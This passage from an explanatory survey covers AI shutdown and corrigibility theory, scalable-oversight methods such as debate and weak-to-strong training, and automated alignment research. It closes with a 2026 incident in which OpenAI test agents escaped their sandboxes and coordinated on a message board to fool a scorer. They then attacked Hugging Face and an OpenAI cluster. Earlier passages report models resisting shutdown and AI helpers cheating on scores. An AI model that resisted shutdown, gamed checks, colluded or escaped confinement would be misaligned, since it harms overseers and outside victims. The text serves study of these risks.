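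Many machines don't meet that condition. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, points out that a chess program searches only among the moves its designers defined, so its goal has no meaning outside the game. Thornley makes a similar point about MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which lacks the information that people could shut it down. An agent with a web browser and a code editor is different because its actions can affect the computers it runs on.

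Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised Omohundro's argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They studied machines that act perfectly to maximise a reward, a number attached to each state of the world. Suppose such a machine must settle permanently in one of 100 states, one of which is being off. If a set of rewards makes "off" the best state, swapping its reward with that of any other state makes staying on best. There are 99 possible swaps, so for every set of rewards that favours shutdown, there are 99 that favour staying on. They proved that, in environments with suitable symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which usually means staying on.

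"Most" here means most of the mathematically possible rewards, but developers do not pick rewards at random or build perfect maximisers. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), cautions that learned behaviour is rarely optimal and that machines can only partly observe most real tasks. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Turner has also argued that trained systems do not generally aim at their reward. The inference from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from humans has even less support. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that Turner and colleagues offer it as a conjecture, without extended argument.

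Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to bring the result closer to real training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They considered all the goals that would have produced perfect behaviour in training, and asked what a machine with one of those goals would do in a new situation where it could shut down. If the goals are equally likely, the swapping argument applies again and the machine probably avoids shutdown.

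In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. That assumption implies that a machine trained not to steal goats or garden snakes has learned nothing about whether to steal an albino snake. Real systems learn general concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases. This is a good objection to the theorem, but it leaves open which general lesson a machine would learn about shutdown, a situation that may be rare in its training. Since 2025, some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, though researchers dispute the cause.

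Thorstad also objects that a machine may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that these could outweigh its reasons to survive. A catastrophe would make most goals harder to achieve. The argument about drives therefore shows that survival is useful to a machine, but how much it would do to survive depends on its other goals. Choosing those goals well would be one way to make it accept shutdown.

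### A machine that asks first

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a goal that would give a machine a reason to keep its own switch working. Their machine wants whatever the human wants, but is unsure what that is. It has a plan in mind, and the plan is worth some amount U to the human, which the human knows and the machine does not. U may be negative. The machine has three options:

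- It can act at once, bypassing the human. On average this is worth E[U], the average of the possible values of U weighted by their probabilities.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means telling the human what it plans to do and letting the human decide whether to switch it off.

A human who judges correctly lets a good plan go ahead, which gives U, and stops a bad one, which gives 0. In either case the result is the larger of U and 0, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The larger of two numbers is never less than either of them, so:

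E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0

Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or stopping. It is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the plan could turn out either way.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting gives an average of 6 − 8 = −2, and stopping gives 0. If the machine defers to a human who is always right, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, for an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6. That is 6 more than the machine can expect from deciding alone, because the human knows whether the plan is good.

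This is why the machine has to assume that the human has reasons for pressing the switch. If the human pressed it at random half the time, deferring would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the machine would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning. A machine can't learn from a lightning strike whether its plan was good, so it has no reason to leave itself exposed to one.

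### When the machine knows better than its overseer

People make mistakes, so suppose the human misjudges good and bad plans alike one time in five. A good plan then goes ahead four times in five, which adds 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8, and a bad plan goes ahead one time in five, which subtracts 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 1.6. Deferring is worth 3.2, which is still better than acting or stopping.

Now suppose the machine has learned more about what the human wants and puts the probability of the good outcome at 0.95. Acting gives 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, while deferring to the same human gives 7.6 − 0.2 = 7.4, so the machine prefers to act without asking. Deferring is worse because most of the plans the human would block are now good ones.

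| Probability that the plan is good | Act | Stop | Defer to a human who is always right | Defer to a human who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

With these payoffs, the machine stops asking this human once it is more than about 89 per cent sure. A more careful human could keep it asking beyond that point, but would have to err less than about one time in ten when the machine is 95 per cent sure, and less than about one time in fifty when it is 99 per cent sure. The machine's incentive to defer weakens as it comes to know better than its overseer.

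Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the machine's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Δ is how much better deferring is than the better of the other two options. π(U) is the probability that the human lets a plan of value U go ahead, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises as plans get better, a rough measure of the human's judgement. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess. As the machine learns, σ² shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the second term remains and Δ becomes negative.

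Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. In the example above, 8.5 and 7.4 are also gains to the human, so if the machine's figure of 0.95 is right, the human does better when the machine doesn't ask.

The machine's probability estimate may be wrong. If the true probability is 0.6, a machine that believes 0.95 will act and lose 2 on average, whereas asking would have gained 3.2. People need an off switch most when a machine is confident and mistaken, but a confident machine has the least reason in this game to leave the switch alone. A superintelligence would have good reason to be confident on most questions, which would make its remaining errors harder for people to catch. Better ways of supervising stronger systems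 would help by lowering the human's error rate.

Designers could try to keep the machine uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine less certain than its evidence warrants does less good for its owner, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the need for a fine balance, because too much certainty weakens the machine's incentive to allow shutdown and too little makes it inefficient.

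The game is also simpler than real life because the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, use those sources to learn about U, and only then decide whether to stop. Later work considers cases where each side knows things the other doesn't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even a machine with the right goal to resist shutdown.

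The largest assumption is that the machine is already trying to serve the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls getting a machine to do this a difficult open problem in its own right. The assumption is circular in the same way as Good's hope for a docile machine, though less so, because the machine in the game doesn't have to know what people want as long as it cares about what they want.

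### Corrigibility

A machine that doesn't share its makers' goals would need some other reason to accept correction. Nate Soares and colleagues called a machine that accepts it "corrigible" in 2015. In Thorstad's summary of their definition, a corrigible machine:

1. tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
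4. preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

They examined making the machine indifferent to whether someone presses the button. Suppose a machine would achieve 100 units of its goal if it kept running and none if someone pressed the button. A designer adds a bonus of 100 that the machine receives only if someone presses the button. The machine then has no reason to stop people from pressing the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If the button breaks and repairing it would mean achieving one unit less of the goal, the machine leaves it broken, which violates the third condition. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the best outcome of this work as a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

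Another approach is to put obedience first. *The Oversight Game* describes a scheme by Nayebi (2025) that ranks a machine's aims in strict order, so that a lower aim matters only when the higher ones are tied. Nayebi proves that the scheme meets the criteria for corrigibility without requiring the machine to be unsure what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also calls for values under which no amount of a lesser good makes up for the loss of a greater one, but it keeps the machine unsure what people want. Under a strict order, the machine would not trade obedience for any gain, however large. In practice, exact ties are rare because almost every action slightly changes the chance of disobeying. Designers would therefore have to prevent the top aim from deciding everything, or the machine would do no useful work.

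*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a change that designers could make to any goal. A machine given the altered goal would plan as if it could refuse a shutdown request without penalty, but would accept the request when it came. It would therefore gain nothing by blocking the request beforehand. The method still depends on training that instils that goal accurately.

Other researchers would give a machine the goal of being shut down, so that it does useful work in order to be switched off, according to a survey of proposals in *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026), by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues. Such a machine would not resist being switched off. But it could also get people to switch it off by behaving alarmingly, so its owners would have to make sure that useful work was the easiest way to reach its goal.

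### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asked how general the difficulty is. He wanted a machine that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems about machines whose choices are consistent in certain ways, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C.

According to one theorem, a machine that prefers what would happen with the button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and a machine that prefers what would happen after a press will try to cause it. The theorem assumes that the machine does not mind tampering with the button as such and gives up nothing by doing so.

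Another theorem shows that a useful machine will rarely lack such a preference. Thornley imagines a machine that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one. For a given length of life, it always prefers more facts. If it is exactly indifferent between three facts in a short life and two in a long one, it must prefer three in a long life to three in a short one. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the machine can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to press the button or to stop it being pressed.

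The remaining theorem concerns patience. A useful machine should be willing to give up 50 facts today to find 101 tomorrow. Thornley shows that such a machine would also give up the 50 facts to avoid being shut down before tomorrow. The more patient a machine is, the more it will sacrifice to avoid shutdown, so developers can't count on the sacrifice to deter it.

An obvious remedy is to train machines to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. Training might teach a machine to avoid only the tricks its trainers thought of, and a powerful machine might find others, such as a decoy button or a misleading argument. Or the dislike might be strong enough to prevent tampering in training, but not when the machine meets an unusually good opportunity.

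Thorstad thinks the theorems leave out the most important event, a person asking the machine to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. He adds that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, and that a machine that cared at all about people would take this into account. Thornley argues that it is hard to build machines that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that a machine that doesn't always do what people want is very different from one that ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

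The part of his reply about evidence relies on the same reasoning as the off-switch game and fails in the same case, when the machine is sure that the person is mistaken. The part about caring is stronger, because a machine that minded disobeying might stop even then. Thornley's theorems do not settle whether training will reliably produce machines that care this much, which is an empirical question.

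### Training machines not to mind when they stop

Two of Thornley's theorems assume that a machine's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley (2025) proposes dropping this assumption in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. People's preferences are not always complete. Someone may have no preference between pistachio ice cream and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If they were exactly indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, they would prefer mint with chips to pistachio.

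The machine in Thornley's proposal has preferences between possible lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are. He proves that, under some further conditions, such a machine is neutral about when it stops. Suppose it will find 10 facts if someone shuts it down early and 20 if late, and each is equally likely. It could raise the chance of the late shutdown to 90 per cent, but the effort would leave it with one fact fewer in either case. An ordinary maximiser would make the effort, because its average would rise from 15 to 18. The neutral machine only compares lives of the same length, so it weighs 9 facts against 10 if it stops early, and 19 against 20 if it stops late. The effort makes both outcomes worse, so it doesn't make it. This holds even if its other goals are bad, so the method could serve as a backup when alignment fails.

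One objection is that others could exploit such a machine. It might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than it started with. A machine that foresaw this might fill the gaps in its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that it could avoid the bad series of trades by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to such a plan irrational, but he points out that an engineer only needs it to be possible.

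In training, a machine goes through the same situation many times and gets a smaller reward each time it repeats a length of time before shutdown that it has already chosen. Because it cannot remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as it can within it. Cullen and colleagues trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this way. They then gave the models written problems of a kind not used in training, in which the models could pay to make a later shutdown more likely. Paying raised the average score but lowered the score for each length. Qwen's average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Paying was the most likely choice in more than half the problems before training and in almost none afterwards.

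This is early evidence. The models were choosing among labelled options in a text, with no real shutdown at stake, and they still gave substantial probability to giving something up to affect their shutdown. Llama also overgeneralised, becoming reluctant to affect its shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every length. Thornley's claim that neutrality is easier to instil reliably than good goals remains untested. Neutrality alone also doesn't rule out a machine building other machines that lack it. One reply, from a discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, is that exact copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral machine would not give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

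Thorstad's main complaint is that neutral machines perform worse. In one of his examples, a machine collects coins in a small maze and can press a button that extends the game from two steps to five. An ordinary machine learns to press it and collects more coins. A neutral one presses it half the time, however many coins the extra steps offer. Cullen and colleagues report that their neutral machines did 11 to 18 per cent better on new mazes than machines trained in the usual way, but their measure counts only the share of available coins a machine collects in the game length it chose. They acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that neutral machines can be useful in that sense too, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test the claim.

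The loss arises only where the machine could extend its own run, and often its owner could decide to extend it instead. But an owner who has to decide may lose time to a rival whose machine continues without being told to. Whether Vinge was right that competition favours the less restricted machine would depend on how much time the owner loses.

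## Weaker supervisors and stronger machines

In the off-switch game, the more often people misjudge a machine's plans, the less reason it has to defer to them. Developers also rely on human judgement to train their models. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. People would not be able to reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted, whether it was safe to run, or whether the assistant answered questions about it honestly.

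Raters who can't judge the work will reward whatever looks good to them, so the model may learn to be convincing instead of correct. This habit may also spread to other behavior. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, cites an experiment in which language models went from flattering users to tampering with their own rewards. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker supervisors, human or machine, judge the work of a stronger system.

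### Debate, decomposition and chains

Most of these methods rely on checking being easier than doing. A programmer who would never have found a bug can often confirm it once a colleague points to the line. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues built on this idea in 2018 when they proposed debate:

1. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers to a question.
2. Over several rounds, each model reads the other's arguments and attacks them.
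3. A weaker judge, either a person or a model, reads the transcript and picks an answer.
4. In training, the model whose answer the judge picked receives the reward.

The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that both models do best by telling the truth. Theorists have proved that if both debaters play optimally, a judge with little computing power can settle questions far too hard for it to answer alone. But Kenton and colleagues point out that these guarantees apply only once training has brought the debaters to their best strategies. A dishonest debater might also make an argument so long and complicated that its honest opponent can detect that it is wrong but can't find the mistake. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues have studied when debate is still reliable despite such arguments.

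Another method is to break a hard task into easier ones. In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person splits a hard question into parts, has copies of a model answer them, and combines the answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes how the combined answer then serves as a training signal for the hard question. The improved model can then help with harder questions. For the million lines of code, the person might ask what each module does and whether it does that correctly. The method fails if the danger lies in how the modules interact and nobody asks about that.

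The third approach is a chain in which people supervise a model slightly more capable than they are, that model supervises a slightly more capable one, and so on. Each supervisor faces only a small gap in ability, but supervision has to work at every step.

### What a strong model learns from a weak one

No superhuman model was available to Burns and colleagues, so they studied an analogy in which a small model took the place of the human supervisor. They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task. It then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

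PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student trained on its labels 75 per cent, and the same model trained on correct labels 90 per cent. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between 60 and 90, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have a PGR of 0.

The student can do better than its supervisor because it has already learned a great deal from reading text. The labels don't need to teach it the task, only to indicate which task its trainers want. In nearly every setting, the students did outperform their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

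- On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2, from 2019, supervised it.
- On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40 per cent when the two models were close in size.
- On predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10 per cent.

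The last task most closely resembles how developers train models, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback alone will probably work poorly for superhuman models.

They also found ways to improve the results, though none worked in every setting. Rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels, raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Chains with two intermediate models helped considerably in chess, slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences.

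Rewarding confidence helps when the student can already produce the right answer. That was likely in these experiments, because the models had been trained on large amounts of text in which people did such tasks well. Burns and colleagues warn that superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out, since no human text demonstrates it. They also warn that future models will be very good at predicting what people think and do, which could make human errors easy to copy. In their tests, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors, but the supervisor was a small model rather than a person.

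### Debate before a weaker judge

Early experiments with human debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Later work had more success. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a large test with language models as debaters. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Two debaters defended opposing answers over three rounds, each writing up to 150 words per round, and a tool marked which of their quotations came from the story. For comparison, the judge also questioned a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time, a set-up called consultancy.

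| Help given to the judge | Correct answers, model judge | Correct answers, human judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. The judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. This is good evidence for the central idea of debate, since persuasive skill helped the judge only when the models had to compete.

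However, these judges could understand the story but hadn't read it, and a genuine quotation can settle a question about a story. A superintelligence would also reason better than its judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore had weaker models judge stronger ones on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, it did little or no better with debate than when answering alone. Beating consultancy is also a weak test when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time.

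In another experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant chose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI models. Judges believed the consultant equally often whether it was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. Judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers in the corresponding debates. Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic, partly because nobody had trained their models to debate or to judge debates.

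Two studies from 2026 give a better idea of when debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposed solutions to coding and logic problems and another criticised them. This helped the judge only if the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reports that when two models worked through their disagreement together instead of debating, the weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better on average and stronger judges did slightly worse.

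The choice of judge also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its main finding in its title, though the results for individual models vary. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent. By the usual standard, the rise was only just statistically significant and the fall was not significant.

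Debate therefore seems to help judges who can check the debaters' claims. A human judging two superintelligences might be able to check very few of their claims, in which case the verdict would depend on which side sounded better.

### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. The group, which includes Max Tegmark, had language models play four games, each model playing sometimes as the overseer and sometimes as the system being overseen. From the results, they gave each model two ratings per game, one for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If G is the overseer's rating in a game and H is its opponent's, then:

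P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Suppose the overseer has a rating of 1,000 and its opponent 1,200. Dividing the 200-point difference by 400 gives 0.5, and 10^0.5 is about 3.16, so the overseer wins with probability 1/4.16, or 24 per cent. It would win half the time if the ratings were equal, and one time in eleven if it were rated 400 points below its opponent.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They then fitted lines showing how skill in each role changes with general ability. In debate, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. In a game about finding hidden flaws in programs, general ability helped the model planting the flaw more than the model looking for it. This was mainly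 because more of the altered programs worked, rather than because the model hid the flaws better. A 400-point gap in general ability can therefore correspond to a large or small gap in a particular game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a secret opponent among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
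| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a hidden flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much better than the others, but a debate judge who guessed between two answers would be right half the time. All four estimates are also extrapolations. The models in the study ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 points in general ability, a spread of 274, so the estimates for a gap of 400 depend on the fitted lines continuing beyond the data.

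The estimates already allow for chains, in which each successfully overseen model becomes the next overseer. A chain succeeds only if every link does. In the simplest case, each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. If D is the general gap to cover, A is the overseer's advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, and n is the number of steps, the chance of success is:

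P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n

Take a gap of 800 points and an advantage of 400:

| Steps | Opponent's lead in each step | Chance of winning each step | Chance that the whole chain holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | −200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | −300 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are best here. More steps would each be easier, but the extra chances to fail would outweigh that gain. If the overseer had no advantage at equal ability, a single step would succeed about 1 per cent of the time and two steps about 0.8 per cent. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best in that case. For Mafia, Debate and Wargames, they found that the best number of steps grows with the gap. For Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps and one step is best for larger gaps.

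Chains therefore work best in tasks that favour the overseer, and designers can look for such tasks. But these calculations treat the steps as independent, and the experiments tested only single steps. In practice, a model that evaded its overseer would become the overseer of the next one, so one failure could compromise every later step. The risk also grows with repeated use. If each use of a chain had a one in ten chance of failing, the chance of seven uses without a failure would be below half.

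### AI systems that do alignment research

AI could also help invent better methods of oversight and training. In 2023, OpenAI announced a plan to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, which would help evaluate and oversee more capable models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) argues that alignment research has to keep up because AI models now contribute to the development of their successors.

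In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to work on the problem OpenAI had studied. The task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, but with much smaller models. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

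The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another successful method failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted.

Some of the same researchers also helped to build agents that correct bad behaviour directly. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (March 2026) reported an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and one kind of jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) tested agents on ten kinds of failure, including deception, privacy violations and seeking power. For each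 failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing the results. Other copies of Claude read the code beforehand and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by training on the test data.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

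Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each proposal. For each failure, the best method the agents found beat the best human proposal. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while six human researchers averaged 20 per cent. However, comparing the agents' best methods with the average person's exaggerates the difference. Anthropic says that Claude's best method for deception did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

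This comparison is still uneven, and Anthropic does not present it as a direct contest. The people had to submit their ideas without testing and revising them, while the agents could try again after each result. Chen and colleagues add that picking the best of roughly 150 scored attempts favours the agents, because some attempts score well by luck. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than the 28 they recruited. They take the result to support a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

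Their last experiment comes closest to one link in a chain where each model helps train a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect audit score using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released. But the two models were very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. Sonnet 5 was also working to improve the same audit score the researchers used to judge its success.

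Anthropic also acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have built a test, and that existing tests only approximate how a model behaves in real use. It adds that the new methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The researchers' first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that are already well characterised.

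### Whether the helpers can be trusted

A helper might secretly sabotage the work, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the plan could fail even if none does. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and include Irving, who first proposed debate.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people decide whether the next generation is safe. People can check the results of much of this work, such as writing code for an experiment. But someone must also judge whether a model that behaved well in tests will behave well elsewhere. They call such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning that the tasks have no clear standard of success and people systematically get them wrong. Human approval is a poor training signal for these tasks because training on it removes the errors that reviewers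 notice and leaves those they miss.

Combining many results is also difficult. Suppose ten tests would each miss a dangerous model half the time. If their errors were independent, all ten would miss it only once in 1,024 cases. If all ten relied on the same mistaken assumption, they could all miss it half the time, and a reviewer who thought them independent would be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs doing research to share more errors than human researchers do, because copies of a model have the same training. They think debate and task decomposition don't yet solve this, since both methods assume that a person can judge each part correctly and that the parts are easy to combine.

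Human researchers make shared mistakes too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that an ether carried light, until experiments and a new theory changed their minds. Most sciences can tolerate such errors because later work corrects them. In alignment research, the correction might come only after someone has released a dangerous machine.

Chen and colleagues largely accept this argument, and cite it as a reason for choosing problems where researchers can judge a method by tests rather than human opinion. It's unclear how much of alignment is like those problems. In all these experiments, researchers could compare the results with known answers or fixed tests, but nobody will have either for whether a new superintelligence is safe. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on questions that experts can answer and other people can't, or on finished research whose outcome the model hasn't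 seen. This would show whether a method improves human judgement, though only across gaps much smaller than the one between humans and a superintelligence.

The plan is less circular than Good's hope that a docile machine would explain how to control it. People can start with a helper weak enough for them to check, and they can use a training method it suggests without trusting it, as long as the method passes independent tests. They need to trust the helper once its judgement becomes part of the evidence that the next machine is safe. So far, the experiments support using AI to reduce known failures, but they provide little evidence about whether it can find unknown ones.

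Even today's AI helpers need monitoring. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not. After its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic also wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

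## The AI agents that left their tests in 2026

OpenAI's models also broke into outside systems, on a larger scale than Anthropic's. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, without any person telling them to. The agents were not superintelligent, but the incident was a practical test of whether AI agents can be confined and whether people can still stop them after they escape.

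### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can attack software. In each task, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to learn what the models could do. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the sandboxes shared a service for installing software, and the agents found weaknesses in it that let them reach one another and the internet.

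Some of the tasks were impossible because of an oversight by the test's designers. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on 8 July. That evening, an agent with an impossible task left a message where other agents could read it. Others began using the same place as a message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

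Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out any flag without doing the task. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got each flag. They began large joint projects to fool or tamper with the scorer, and one agent handed out many of the assignments.

The attack grew out of these projects. On 9 July an agent broke into a customer's application at Modal, another cloud company. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and by the next day agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. They gained administrator control of parts of those systems and obtained some private data. They could also have changed the company's private source code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, though Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.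 Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for about 5 per cent.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to a summary by the blogger Philipp Dubach. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had reported the intrusion to the police but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Meanwhile, the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. A security alert that day led OpenAI to the agents. On 20 July it connected them to the attack on Hugging Face, and on 21 July it admitted responsibility in a statement covered by Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

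The alert came eleven days after the first message on the board. The victim had stopped the part of the attack directed at it a week before OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

### What the agents were after

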